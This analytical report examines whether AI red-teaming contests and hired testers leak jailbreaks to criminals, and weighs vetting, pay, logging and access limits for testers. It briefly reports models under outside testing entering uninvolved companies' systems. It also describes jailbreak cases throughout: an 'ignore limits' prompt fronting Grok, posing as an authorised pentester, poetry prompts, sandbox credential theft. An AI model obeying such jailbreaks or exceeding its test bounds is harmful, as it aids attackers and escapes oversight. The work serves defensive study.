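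On 21 June, Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, which scans websites for weaknesses. "Pentest" is short for penetration test, an authorised attack on a computer system. The tool combines 14 conventional scanning programs with Claude and GLM-5, an open-weight model. Trim said he had adapted part of the tool from a leaked system prompt for Anthropic's Fable 5. A system prompt contains a developer's standing instructions to a model.

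Maor calls the tool commercially deployed, but Trim offered free access to the first 50 users and was still looking for partners to help him make money from it, so it is unclear whether anybody had paid. Most of the details come from Trim's own advertising, and Cato sells protection against people like him. The free guide is better evidence, because in it a criminal teaches jailbreaks to other criminals, at least one of whom took an informed interest. Trim claimed that his income depended on these methods. Maor does not say where Trim learned them.

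### Kriminal.ai

Trim's readers had to apply his lessons themselves, but customers of Kriminal.ai only have to ask a question. Kriminal is a chatbot for criminals that is advertised openly on the web, with paid plans from $12.99 to $99 a month. Its sellers claim it is an independent model with no safeguards. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* concluded that it is mostly Grok, xAI's model, with a jailbreak in front of it.

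ThreatDown, a security company, read the code that Kriminal's website sends to visitors' browsers. The code listed xAI as the main supplier of answers, and named other companies that supplied models, web search and payments. The researchers then asked the chatbot to drop its persona and name its model, and it answered that it was Grok 4. They also got it to reveal its instructions, which are added to every request and tell the model to ignore any limits on its output.

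SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) points out that the link to Grok rests on both the code and the chatbot's answers, while the link to Claude rests on the code alone. ThreatDown treats the chatbot's answers as suggestive, since the operators could make it claim anything. The two kinds of evidence don't match exactly, because the code named versions of Grok 3, but they point to the same company, which is more important.

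Kriminal advertised more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. Even if these unverified figures are true, they come to only about eight messages per user, which doesn't suggest that criminals depend on it. Earlier services worked similarly. TechRadar's *Watch out AI fans* reported that versions of WormGPT, a name used for several criminal chatbots, ran on Grok and Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral.

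These services matter to the argument about testing because one working jailbreak can serve every customer, including people with no skill. But Kriminal's operators did not need a professional tester to think of the jailbreak that ThreatDown recovered. It was an instruction to disregard the rules, an old and crude technique, and free examples have circulated for years.

### Whether research and contests supply the jailbreaks

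Hobbyists were jailbreaking chatbots before companies held large contests to do it. Users began pushing ChatGPT past its safeguards as soon as OpenAI launched it in late 2022, according to Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*, and role-play was already a common method. Researchers then learned from the hobbyists. PsyPost's *LLM red teamers* covers a study that catalogued 35 techniques after people had shared their successes on social media and in closed Discord channels. For these well-known kinds of attack, professionals seem to have learned at least as much from the public as the public did from them.

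Malicious users could still learn newer methods from published research. The Indian Express reported that researchers in Italy found that requests written as poetry got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems, and anyone who read about it could try the idea. Misuse is plausible, but this doesn't show that it has happened. Stronger evidence would be criminals using a distinctive method only after it was published. Writing in verse is such a general idea that it would be hard to tell whether a criminal had copied it or thought of it independently.

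The evidence about tools is firmer. Anthropic found that at least two of the groups it banned had used public programs such as PentAGI, which organises AI agents to carry out an attack in stages. Guru and colleagues describe how the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 connected Claude to open-source penetration testing tools. Trim built his product around similar tools. Criminals do obtain the tools that professionals use in authorised tests when those tools are public, which is some reason to worry about publishing automated attackers trained on contest entries. This evidence is less relevant to individual jailbreaks, which may stop working once a developer responds.

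Criminals also seem to read published findings. Anthropic describes an extortionist who appeared to collect reports submitted to HackerOne and other bug bounties while researching particular targets. The reports concerned ordinary software, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them led to a break-in. Still, of these cases, this one most closely matches the fear that a testing programme's records will guide an attacker, though the extortionist wouldn't have needed a leak if the reports were already public.

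### Whether hired testers supply them

Proving the claim about hired testers would require a case in which a company hired someone to attack its model, that person found a method through the work, and someone used the method in a crime. For Trim and Kriminal, there is evidence of a jailbreak and of people who wanted to misuse it, but none that connects the jailbreak to a hired tester.

Some of Anthropic's cases relate to the claim indirectly. The extortionist who collected bounty reports also claimed to have earned legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies he had broken into and was extorting. If so, he was both a paid software tester and a criminal, and a bounty can attract someone who has no intention of following the rules. However, he was not testing AI models, and there is no sign that the bounties taught him to attack. They seem to have been extra income from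 skills he already had.

A Chinese-speaking espionage group included two computing undergraduates. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was applying for a job in offensive operations at another. He too combined legitimate security training with illegal attacks early in his career. Because his training was in ordinary hacking, his case supports the general worry about teaching skills to malicious users but doesn't show that AI testing adds to it.

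In another case, a Russian-speaking criminal planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated evaluation sandbox, an isolated system for running tests, and stole the credentials it held, including keys to several companies' models. The criminal then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not released. More than a dozen approaches failed. Attackers can exploit an honest vendor's testing system, so a company that gives outsiders access to an unguarded model has to consider their computer security as well as whether they can be trusted.

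None of these cases connects a hired tester's finding to a later crime. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because investigators usually want to stop an operation and identify the people behind it, and have much less reason to find out who first wrote a prompt.

### Criminals who pose as testers

Malicious users can benefit from the existence of testing without learning anything from a tester, by claiming to be testers themselves. When Anthropic disclosed the November 2025 espionage campaign, it reported that the attackers had presented their work to Claude as authorised security testing. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, and the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. Guru and colleagues gave the attackers their maximum risk score of 100.

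Other attackers use the same excuse. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes state-linked groups that pose as security experts to a model, for example as a senior security auditor. One of Trim's methods was to pose as a legitimate auditor before making the harmful request. The Indian Express reported that in spring 2026, researchers at the security company LayerX found that Claude would attack a network if they told it they were "pentesting". LayerX told Anthropic, but the weakness was still there weeks later.

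Attackers who claim to be doing a penetration test are difficult to screen out because the claim is often true of people who make it. A security team may scan its own network for weaknesses to fix them, and an attacker may run the same scan to find a way in. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, say that most people who ask AI models for this kind of help are developers, students and defenders. If Anthropic made Claude refuse anyone who mentioned a penetration test, it would stop some attackers and a larger number of people trying to protect their own systems.

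The cover story depends on the profession of ethical hacking, which is much older than chatbots, so AI companies did not create this problem by hiring attackers. The excuse would be just as believable if one AI developer closed its bounty and dismissed its red team. Models should instead give little weight to what users say about themselves. Oathout and colleagues, who test models for the data company Scale AI, ignore the user's stated role when they grade a conversation and look at what the user asks for. If the request names a victim, the model fails as soon as it describes a method.

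That approach has limits, since an attacker can leave out the victim's name or split the job into harmless-looking parts. Scale's graders judge the whole conversation to catch split-up jobs, but an attacker who spreads the parts across several accounts or companies would be harder to catch. A developer can also ask for proof that a user is a real tester, but then the people who check the proof, rather than the model, have to tell testers from attackers.

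### What criminals could use instead

The harm a leaked jailbreak adds depends on what else the criminal could have used. Someone who wants a convincing fraud script can get one from an open-weight model that won't refuse the request, so the leak helps them little.

Oathout and colleagues measured the difference in September 2026 by sending six models 1,849 prompts written by people. The prompts asked for eight kinds of help with cyberattacks and used 20 tactics to win cooperation. Another AI model judged the answers, counting an answer as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, an open-weight model, gave violating answers to 44% of the prompts. The closed frontier models (the most advanced models whose developers keep the files private) all stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%, or at most 18 prompts each.

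Scale sells this kind of testing, so it benefits when companies believe that models differ and that the differences need measuring. The 44% figure is for one open-weight model, and others may do better. The prompts also included tactics meant to get around refusals, so the figure is not the rate for plain requests. But trying each prompt only once made the test too easy on the model, since a criminal can keep rephrasing a request.

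*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports similar evidence from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no products to sell. Its testers found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. They eventually compromised every model they tested, but getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful requests.

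Criminals can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards altogether. The Indian Express describes a method called Heretic that does this with very little effort. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the paper that people could now do it from a phone. Researchers studying open models on publicly accessible servers found hundreds whose operators had deliberately removed the safeguards, according to a news report reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. As a last resort, Trim's guide suggested running an unrestricted model on a rented server, at $3 an hour.

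For simple fraud and routine malware, then, a leaked jailbreak for a closed model may help a malicious user very little. But that also weakens the case for testing. If a free model already gives a malicious user nine-tenths of the help, both H in the illustrative model and the harm that testing prevents fall to a tenth of what they were. A company can't argue that leaks are harmless because criminals have alternatives and also claim that fixing the same jailbreaks prevents a lot of crime.

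A jailbreak is more valuable when it works on a closed model that can do things open models can't. Anthropic describes operators who used Claude to search security products and network equipment for unknown flaws, and one of their automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. If only the strongest models can do this, the alternatives barely reduce the value of a jailbreak. In Guru and colleagues' data, only 54 of the 832 accounts had used Claude to move between computers in a victim's network, but those accounts had the highest average risk. The harm from a leak may likewise depend on a small number of capable users.

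Criminals' choices suggest that they think the better models are worth extra effort. Trim recommended Claude first and the unrestricted model last. Kriminal's operators rented Grok when they could have run a free model, and the attacker who broke into the evaluation sandbox kept trying to reach an unreleased Claude. Convenience may explain part of this, because large models need expensive hardware and a stolen key makes someone else pay for it. But criminals would have little reason to make this effort if a free model did everything they wanted.

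A leak is therefore most dangerous when the jailbreak took hours of skilled work and unlocks abilities no free model has. Companies pay specialists to find this kind of jailbreak. In the cases it published in September 2026, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Little is known yet about what criminals would do with a good jailbreak for such a model.

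### Why it is hard to trace a jailbreak to its source

A developer that catches someone using a jailbreak sees the prompt but seldom learns where it came from, and the user may have reworded it several times. People using stolen keys appear under the real customer's name, and xAI would see Kriminal's account rather than the people paying Kriminal. If someone works out a method on one company's model and uses it on another's, neither company has the whole history. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that more of the people it banned seemed to be using several models.

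Comparing dates would help show whether a technique came from a tester. Suppose a tester reports an unusual jailbreak on 1 May. If the developer finds the same method in a banned account's activity from March, the tester was not its source. If the method first appears on 10 May, it may have leaked, or someone may have rediscovered it. The short gap alone is little evidence of a leak, because rediscoveries in Herr and colleagues' data often came within a month.

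A fairer test would compare outside testers' findings with employees' findings that were about equally hard to discover. If misuse followed the outsiders' findings much more often, leaks by outsiders would be a likely explanation. The company could also give each tester slightly different test material, so that a leaked copy could be traced to the tester who received it. Developers would need to pool these results where they can, since one company may have too few leaks to study.

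It would be harder to measure what testers do with their skills. Suppose somebody followed all 621 people who registered for Microsoft's prompt-injection contest and found that none had later misused an AI system. The true rate among people like them could still be as high as about 0.5%, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing no cases. Across several contests with thousands of entrants, that rate would mean a fair number of offenders.

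If some contestants did turn to crime, the contest might not be the cause, because people who enjoy breaking into systems may be more likely both to enter contests and to commit crimes. Researchers could better judge the effect of testing in an invitation-only programme by comparing applicants who were only just accepted with those who only just missed out, since the two groups should be otherwise similar. Companies and researchers would need a lawful way to follow both groups without treating everyone in them as a suspect.

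The claim about contests is easier to check. HackAPrompt has published entries from one of its contests, and Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) have analysed more than 2 million real chatbot conversations, some of them from jailbreaking communities, to study how complex jailbreaks are. Researchers could search conversations like these for close copies of the published entries and see whether the copies first appeared before or after the contest. Anthropic could also review its 832 banned accounts and record, where the conversations show it, whether the user had copied a known jailbreak and when that jailbreak became public.

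## Choosing testers and paying them

A developer can seldom trace a jailbreak to its source after someone has misused it. It has more control earlier, when it chooses testers and sets their pay. It can open a contest to almost anyone, or accept only applicants whose names and work it has checked.

### What open contests and vetted programmes check

An open contest may have few entry requirements. In mid-2025, the terms of the Arena, Gray Swan's public contest platform, required contestants to be at least 18 and barred participation from Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Cuba. Contestants could register only once, had to write every attack by hand, and could not share jailbreaks until the organisers had awarded the prizes. These rules keep the contest fair, but Gray Swan learns almost nothing from them about what contestants intend to do afterwards.

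OpenAI asks for more when the subject is biology. In July 2026, it turned a temporary bounty for universal jailbreaks of its biological safeguards into a permanent private programme (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants must give their name, affiliation and experience, already have a ChatGPT account, and sign an NDA if accepted. OpenAI does not explain how it checks the answers, but it can at least confirm an employer, and the account may show how the applicant has used its models before. However, questions about experience test competence more than honesty, so they could let in a malicious user with a good CV and would probably exclude an honest beginner.

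Vetting of this kind can exclude talented people. According to Kahn, the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who turned out to be good at tricking models. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who had taken part in early public jailbreaking. Their jobs included professor, penetration tester, artist, game designer and inventory worker at a cannabis farm. An application form that asked for an affiliation might have deterred several of them. The paper also cites a study of 92 people by Yu and colleagues, in which users with no computing background jailbroke models, although those who thought they knew more about jailbreaking tended to do better.

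This argument for openness may be getting weaker. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacks on AI agents, which browse the web and act for their users, take much more technical skill than attacks on the chatbots of 2024. He said fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work. If so, the people who do well in an open contest will increasingly be those a vetted programme would have accepted anyway.

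The added risk of openness is also smaller when contestants attack a model that the public can already use, since a malicious user doesn't need a contest to try jailbreaks on ChatGPT. But contestants, unlike ordinary users, have permission to attack, so they needn't worry that repeated attempts will get them banned. They also get a list of targets and, in some contests, immediate feedback on whether an attack has worked, which helps anyone trying to learn.

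### Anthropic's two tests of its filters

Anthropic tested its filters first with invited testers and then with the public, so its results look like a natural comparison of the two approaches. The table uses Anthropic's published figures.

| | Invited programme | Public demonstration, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Prototype that refused too many harmless requests | Updated version that refused fewer and cost less to run |
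| Length | Two months | One week |
| Task | Ten forbidden questions | Eight questions about chemical weapons |
| People counted | 183 active participants | 339 who passed at least one question |
| Time spent | More than 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Top reward | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and another on the borderline |

The filters in the public demonstration held for five days. On the sixth and seventh, four contestants, one of them a team of two, got through all eight levels. Their success does not show that invited specialists had missed something, because the two groups attacked different systems. The specialists' prototype blocked so much that Anthropic considered it impractical to deploy, and a filter that refuses more harmless requests will probably stop more attacks. Anthropic reported that the updated version used in the demonstration was about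 as robust, but it based this on automated tests, which may miss attacks that people would find. In one of these tests, 4.4% of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks got through, compared with 86% when the model had no filters.

Anthropic also counted invited testers and public participants differently. It called an invited tester active after 15 queries and three blocked attempts, even if the tester never got a forbidden answer, but the figure of 339 for the public demonstration includes only people who had already succeeded once. The demonstration drew 13,960 people, who spent more than 10,000 hours on it in more than 800,000 chats.

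Chance could explain the difference too. If the invited testers had been just as good and their target just as hard, the rate of one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours would have given them about a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours, assuming that discoveries come at a constant average rate. The two results would therefore be poor evidence about openness even if the systems had been the same.

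The public demonstration is better evidence of who does the useful work. Only 2.4% of the people who tried it passed the first question. The other 13,600 or so spent an average of about half an hour each, so they probably contributed little and learned little. The contest's benefit and any danger from the training were concentrated in a few hundred people. At least one of the winners, Tagliabue, had already won HackAPrompt, so he could have been invited directly.

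Anthropic acknowledged that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Contestants learned from an automated grader whether an answer contained enough harmful detail, whereas a malicious user would have to follow the instructions to find out if they worked. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, but in normal use it could update them and investigate people who kept triggering them. The grader made the test more efficient, but it also gave contestants better practice than they could have got on their own. To reduce this effect, a company could give quick feedback only to vetted testers and make everyone else wait for a result.

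### Gray Swan's Arena

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with its largest contest so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI are sponsoring $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan planned to add new tasks each week until 2 November. Contestants attack agents with prompt injection. According to Kahn, every model on the public site keeps its safeguards. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI developers, in which vetted people under NDAs sometimes attack models without safeguards.

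The new Arena is meant to produce testers as well as findings. It has beginner challenges that stay open between major contests, and certificates that people can show to employers. Gray Swan may invite the best performers to test real systems. It also promises that its weekly practice series, *Proving Ground*, will give people a verified record that helps them get well-paid security work. Gray Swan went further to recruit beginners in a 2025 contest for the UK AI Security Institute, offering $100 to each of the first 50 newcomers to break a model. The ten people with the most successful attacks could have a fast-tracked job interview at Gray Swan or the institute.

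The same lessons can help both defenders and attackers, and the move from chatbots to agents makes this more serious. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot still has to act on the harmful information it provides, but a successful prompt injection can cause harm directly, for example by making an agent send its user's private data to the attacker. The skills needed for such an attack are also harder to learn from an old forum post.

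Fredrikson believes that an undergraduate with no technical background could become "pretty competent" without years of experience. That helps recruitment, but it also means the course could teach a malicious user fairly quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that people of moderate skill gain most from published research. Their argument applies here because lessons for beginners are designed to give them moderate skill.

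There are also good arguments for the Arena. Defenders need people who understand these attacks, and Fredrikson says that Gray Swan has had to work hard to keep its community of about 15,000 from shrinking. A tester with a certificate, a public record and a chance of paid work also has a reason to obey the law, though that reason is weaker for people with little prospect of a job. Nearly 2,000 people entered the 2025 contest, so about one in 200 could get a fast-tracked interview. To judge whether the Arena mainly trains defenders, one would want to know how many of its beginners later do paid testing and what the rest go on to do.

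Organisers can also give beginners tasks that teach less about causing harm. The 2025 contest set aside $10,000 for people who found harmless requests that models wrongly refused. To find these requests, contestants had to study a model's behaviour closely, but they didn't have to make it give a dangerous answer. More prizes like this would let newcomers show ability and care before they moved on to attacks.

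### What testers earn

Most contestants earn little or nothing. Anthropic paid $55,000 for its public demonstration, all of it to the four winning entries. Split equally among the 339 people who passed a question, the money would have come to about $162 each (about $15 an hour). Split among everyone who tried, it would have been about $4 each. Croft reports in *Agent Red-Teaming* that the 2025 contest paid $171,000 for 62,000 successful attacks, which is less than $3 per success and about $86 per contestant.

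Bettridge, the games-company engineer who earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges, did better than this average, but he could not have lived on the money. Contestants might reasonably feel underpaid, since Forbes reports that Gray Swan recently raised $40 million at a valuation of $200 million and describes their data as the company's advantage over its competitors.

OpenAI has moved towards fewer people and larger rewards. In July 2026 it raised the top reward in its biological programme, paid for a universal jailbreak, from $25,000 to $50,000. Even this may be modest pay for the work involved. If testers needed a combined 3,700 hours to find a universal jailbreak, as in Anthropic's demonstration, the old reward would have come to less than $7 an hour and the new one to about $13.50. The comparison is rough because the systems are different, but it shows why a company that needs steady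 work from a rare specialist may do better to pay by the hour.

Criminals might offer more, although there is little sound evidence on what they pay for jailbreaks. Trim gave his guide away, and Kriminal's subscribers pay to use a chatbot rather than to get the jailbreak behind it. Prices for software exploits are easier to find and much higher. The Hacker News' *Defense Contractor Employee Jailed for Selling 8 Zero-Days to Russian Broker* (2026) reports that Operation Zero, a Russian company that buys and resells exploits, has offered up to $4 million for ways to break into Telegram and $20 million for tools that break into Android phones and iPhones.

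Those prices are a poor guide to the value of a jailbreak. A phone exploit can give a buyer the owner's messages and location, and may work until the owner installs an update. A jailbreak gets answers from a model, and the developer can change that model the same day. Prompt injection could be closer in value to a phone exploit, because it can expose other people's data. The US Treasury says Operation Zero has also tried to develop ways to extract personal information that people upload to AI applications. A reliable attack on a popular AI agent could therefore interest the same broker.

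A company doesn't have to match criminal prices to get honest reports. A tester who sells to criminals risks prison and the loss of a lawful career, and most people would not want to help criminals even if the risk were small. These people would report a jailbreak for $25,000 as readily as for $50,000, though they may spend longer looking if the reward is larger. A dishonest tester can sell a finding and then claim the reward too. Raising the reward therefore probably changes the decision of only a few testers who are undecided between reporting and selling.

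The terms of payment may matter as much as the amount. Anthropic announced prizes only for the first person to pass all eight levels and the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It later paid two other contestants who had finished, but two who had passed seven levels won nothing, even though they knew how to get past most of the filters. OpenAI says it may pay smaller amounts for partial success, at its discretion. A fixed payment for partial findings would give testers a stronger reason to report them, because they would know in advance how much they would be paid.

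### Whether prizes encourage misuse

Hobbyists were jailbreaking chatbots before companies offered large prizes for it, so money is not the only motive. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed in December 2022 and January 2023 mostly said they did it out of curiosity and for fun, and some wanted to make the technology safer.

The interviews are much weaker evidence that jailbreakers are harmless. All the participants denied any wish to do harm, but Inie and colleagues accept that people would be unlikely to admit crimes to them. The researchers also recruited people who discussed their methods openly, and they defined red teaming as non-malicious. Anyone using jailbreaks for fraud would have had good reason to avoid both the public discussions and the interviews.

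People who attack systems out of curiosity can also do damage. Inie and colleagues recall the 1988 worm, a small program that spread by itself and brought down much of the early internet. Robert Tappan Morris made it "simply to see if it could be done". Supporters of contests can also cite this example, because someone who wants to see if an attack works would do less harm in a closed test environment than on a live network.

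That defence assumes that people attack contest models instead of other systems. They might attack both, or come to enjoy it in the contest and continue elsewhere. Developers could check whether contests have these effects. Anthropic opened its public demonstration on 3 February without a prize and announced one on 5 February. It could compare the people who joined before and after the announcement. If those who joined later had less experience or came mainly for the money, the prize probably widened the group of people taking part. Anthropic could also check whether contestants made more or fewer attempts to jailbreak Claude through their ordinary accounts in the following months.

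Prizes can delay the spread of attacks. A hobbyist might post a new method right away, but the Arena barred contestants from sharing jailbreaks before the awards, which gave them a reason to wait and gave developers some time to respond.

Defenders of open contests sometimes compare them with university hacking courses, which teach students to break into computers so that they can protect them. The comparison supports supervised programmes better than open ones. A university knows who its students are, can teach the law alongside the techniques, and has months to notice problems. The organiser of an online contest may have only a username and a confirmation of age. Also, universities may teach hacking without knowing whether the teaching is safe. To find out, researchers would have to compare later offending by students who took these courses with that of similar students who studied other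 parts of computing.

### Security professionals who turned to crime

Some people with respectable security careers commit serious crimes. In October 2025, American prosecutors charged Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin with attacking companies in 2023 using BlackCat, ransomware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. According to CyberScoop's *Prosecutors allege incident response pros used ALPHV/BlackCat*, Goldberg managed a team at Sygnia that helped companies recover from attacks, and Martin worked at DigitalMint, where he negotiated with ransomware gangs for victims. A third man, Angelo Martino, was also a negotiator at DigitalMint.

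The three rented the ransomware from the gang that made it in return for 20% of any ransom. One victim, a medical company, paid about $1.2 million. A judge sentenced Goldberg and Martin to four years each in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*). Martino received 70 months in July 2026. The gang had also paid him to reveal how much five of his employer's clients were prepared to pay, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*.

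Peter Williams held a more senior position as general manager of Trenchant, a branch of the defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the American government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole eight exploits and sold them for up to $4 million to the broker Operation Zero, which passed them to at least one unauthorised user. Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 and received a sentence of seven years and three months.

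None of these men tested AI models. There is no sign that their professional training made them criminals, and it was not always what made the crimes possible. Williams and Martino abused the access their jobs gave them, Williams by selling his employer's exploits and Martino by selling his clients' secrets. For an AI company, the closest equivalent would be a trusted tester or employee who copies a collection of other people's findings. A stranger in a public contest has no access to such a collection, so he can misuse only what he has discovered himself.

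The cases show that legitimate work in security doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but they can't show how common such betrayals are, because they include only people investigators caught. Allan Liska, an analyst quoted in The Record's *Ransomware incident responder gave info to BlackCat cybercriminals during negotiations, DOJ alleges*, thought a small number of people in the industry would find the money criminals make a "huge temptation".

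### What vetting could have caught

All of these men would probably have passed an ordinary background check. Published accounts of the prosecutions mention no earlier convictions. Martin had spent six years in the Marine Corps and Goldberg had also served in the military, according to Information Age's *Cybersecurity professionals jailed for ransom attacks*. iTnews' *Seven years' prison for Australian who sold zero-days to Russia* reports that Williams had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency. He had presumably been through stricter checks there than any AI contest would run. All of them could have listed an impressive affiliation and years of experience on a form like OpenAI's.

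Closer vetting might have raised some questions. Goldberg allegedly told the FBI that he had joined the scheme to get out of debt, and a credit check might have revealed the debt. DigitalMint says that its two former employees had links to ransomware schemes before it hired them. The company has an interest in saying that the trouble began before they arrived, but the Justice Department also says that DigitalMint hired Martin after the conspiracy had begun. Careful questioning of his associates could conceivably have stopped the company from hiring him.

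More thorough checks, however, turn away many honest people. Suppose 1,000 people apply to test a model, and five of them would later misuse what they learned. A check that catches three of the five but wrongly rejects 10% of the honest applicants would exclude about 100 harmless people and let two dangerous ones through. These figures are invented, and no company can reliably estimate the real ones. Debt is an especially crude sign of risk because it is common and seldom leads to crime. A company that rejected everyone who owed money would also lose some of the people who would benefit most from a reward.

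No check at hiring can catch a change that comes later. Williams sold exploits over three years, and ongoing monitoring of who copied sensitive files would have been more likely to stop him than another interview about his past. After Martino's crimes came to light, DigitalMint moved negotiations to systems that keep a record, and one of its founders now oversees every negotiation. An AI company can similarly record which findings each tester opens and review each tester's access from time to time.

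Vetting is most useful when a tester will receive something that an ordinary user can't get. In a contest to attack a public model with its safeguards on, a long background check would turn away many skilled testers and remove little danger. The check is easier to justify for a private programme that tests a model on biological weapons, where one dishonest tester could do much more harm and the company needs relatively few people.

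### Replacing some testers with a model

A company can also automate part of the testing so that it teaches fewer people to attack. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trains to find prompt injections. During training, OpenAI rewards GPT-Red for making other models fail, and rewards those models for resisting the attacks and finishing their tasks. On scenarios recreated from an earlier public contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, while human testers succeeded in only a small share.

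OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company, so it can run the same attacks repeatedly without training another group of outsiders. This replaces many small risks with one large one, the theft of GPT-Red. GPT-Red also doesn't cover every kind of attack. It specialises in prompt injection, and in the month Help Net Security described it, OpenAI doubled the reward it offers people for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards.

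## Limiting what testers can reach

No screening process catches every malicious applicant, and someone can steal an honest tester's password. A company can reduce the damage in both cases by limiting what any tester can reach. It has to decide which model to use, which safeguards to leave on, where to run the test, what records to keep and which dangerous questions to assign. Most of these limits also make the test less like a real attack, so they can hide the weaknesses the company is paying testers to find.

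### The model and its safeguards

OpenAI limited the early rounds of its biology bounty to one product at a time. The *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) covered only ChatGPT agent, and the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. With a narrow scope, the company knows where the permitted attacks will come from and can treat similar attacks elsewhere as suspicious. But one model may have different filters in different products, so a jailbreak that fails in Codex might work somewhere else.

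OpenAI invited people to attack ChatGPT agent after releasing it, so testers got no access that customers lacked. But malicious users could look for the same weaknesses at the same time. A company that tests before release can fix weaknesses first, but its testers get early access to a model that other people may want.

The choice of safeguards involves a similar compromise. If the company leaves them all on, a tester can get only what a skilled malicious user could also get from the public product. But a strong safeguard can hide a weak one. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's training makes it refuse 90% of harmful requests, and a separate filter stops 99% of the harmful answers it still gives. Of 1,000 harmful requests, 100 get past the training and only one gets past both. The company sees a single failure and may think the model is well protected. If somebody later finds a way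 round the filter, all 100 get through. The company could have discovered the weakness in the training by turning the filter off for a few trusted testers.

Turning off one safeguard at a time reveals less dangerous material than handing over an unguarded model, and it shows which safeguard is stopping attacks. People who study what an unguarded model can do need to know biology or chemistry, but they don't need to know how to jailbreak. A company can therefore give the unguarded model to a few scientists and keep it away from most of its hired attackers, although some do attack such models in Gray Swan's private contests.

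### Whose computers the test runs on

It is usually safest for the company to keep the model on its own servers and let testers connect to it. Testers never receive the model's files, and the company can end their access immediately. If it sends them the files, it can't be sure of getting every copy back. But remote testers normally see only the model's answers, so they may miss weaknesses that someone with the files could find by studying how the model produces those answers. Remote testers also have to show the company everything they try.

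When a contractor runs the test in its own environment, the company also depends on the contractor's security. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group had gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was releasing only to selected companies. According to The Next Web, the users belonged to a private Discord channel that gathers information about unreleased AI models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models.

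The evidence for this is fairly good. Bloomberg relied on a person familiar with the matter but also saw documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no indication that the activity had spread further, but it did not confirm the rest of the account. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), the group got in on the day Anthropic announced the model and used it regularly afterwards, though not for cybersecurity.

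The people in this account apparently relied, at least in part, on one person's access, as Fortune (2026) also reported. They didn't have to jailbreak anything or learn a tester's methods. A company can reduce this risk by making contractors work inside its own systems, on accounts that open only from approved computers. This slows testing and gives the company more control over people who are supposed to judge its model independently.

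Testing firms also have to keep the model from reaching systems outside the test. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed incidents from that year in which models that outside firms were testing entered the systems of real companies. Those companies had not agreed to take part in any test. This risk is separate from teaching attackers, and vetting testers more carefully would not have protected the companies, because the models did the damage.

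As a precaution, a company can cut the test off from the internet or let the model reach only a short list of addresses. But a model in a closed network can't download a tool or look up a recent software flaw, so the test may underestimate what the model could do for a real attacker. The company can copy useful parts of the internet into the closed network, though it has to build the copy and check that nothing in it connects to the outside. Someone should also watch the test and be able to stop it.

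### What to record

Logging who connected, when, from where and what they asked lets a company notice when a tester starts downloading old findings at night, or when one account is active in two countries. If several people shared a contractor's credentials in the Mythos case, a log might have shown it. Logs help only if somebody reads them, and Anthropic's statement that it was investigating "a report" suggests, but doesn't prove, that it learned of the access from someone outside the company.

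Logging can also change who takes part and what they try. The jailbreaker Pliny, for example, stayed out of Anthropic's contest over how the company handled contestants' data. Other skilled people may take part but withhold their best methods, which may lead the company to overestimate its safeguards. Paying by the hour doesn't solve this, because the company can't tell whether a tester has run out of ideas or is holding some back.

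A full log of a successful test contains working attacks and dangerous answers that a thief would want, so the company can keep two separate records. The first holds names, times and question numbers for its security staff to read. The second holds the prompts and answers, and only the people who grade and fix findings can open it. After grading, they can delete the dangerous part of an answer but keep the prompt, which the developer needs to repeat the test.

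### Measuring a safeguard with fixed questions

The choice of questions determines what a successful tester learns. If a company tells testers to get anything dangerous out of a model, the testers have to think up dangerous things to ask, and some will do research they would never otherwise have done. The company then needs an expert to judge each unfamiliar answer. A fixed set of questions avoids most of this research and expert review.

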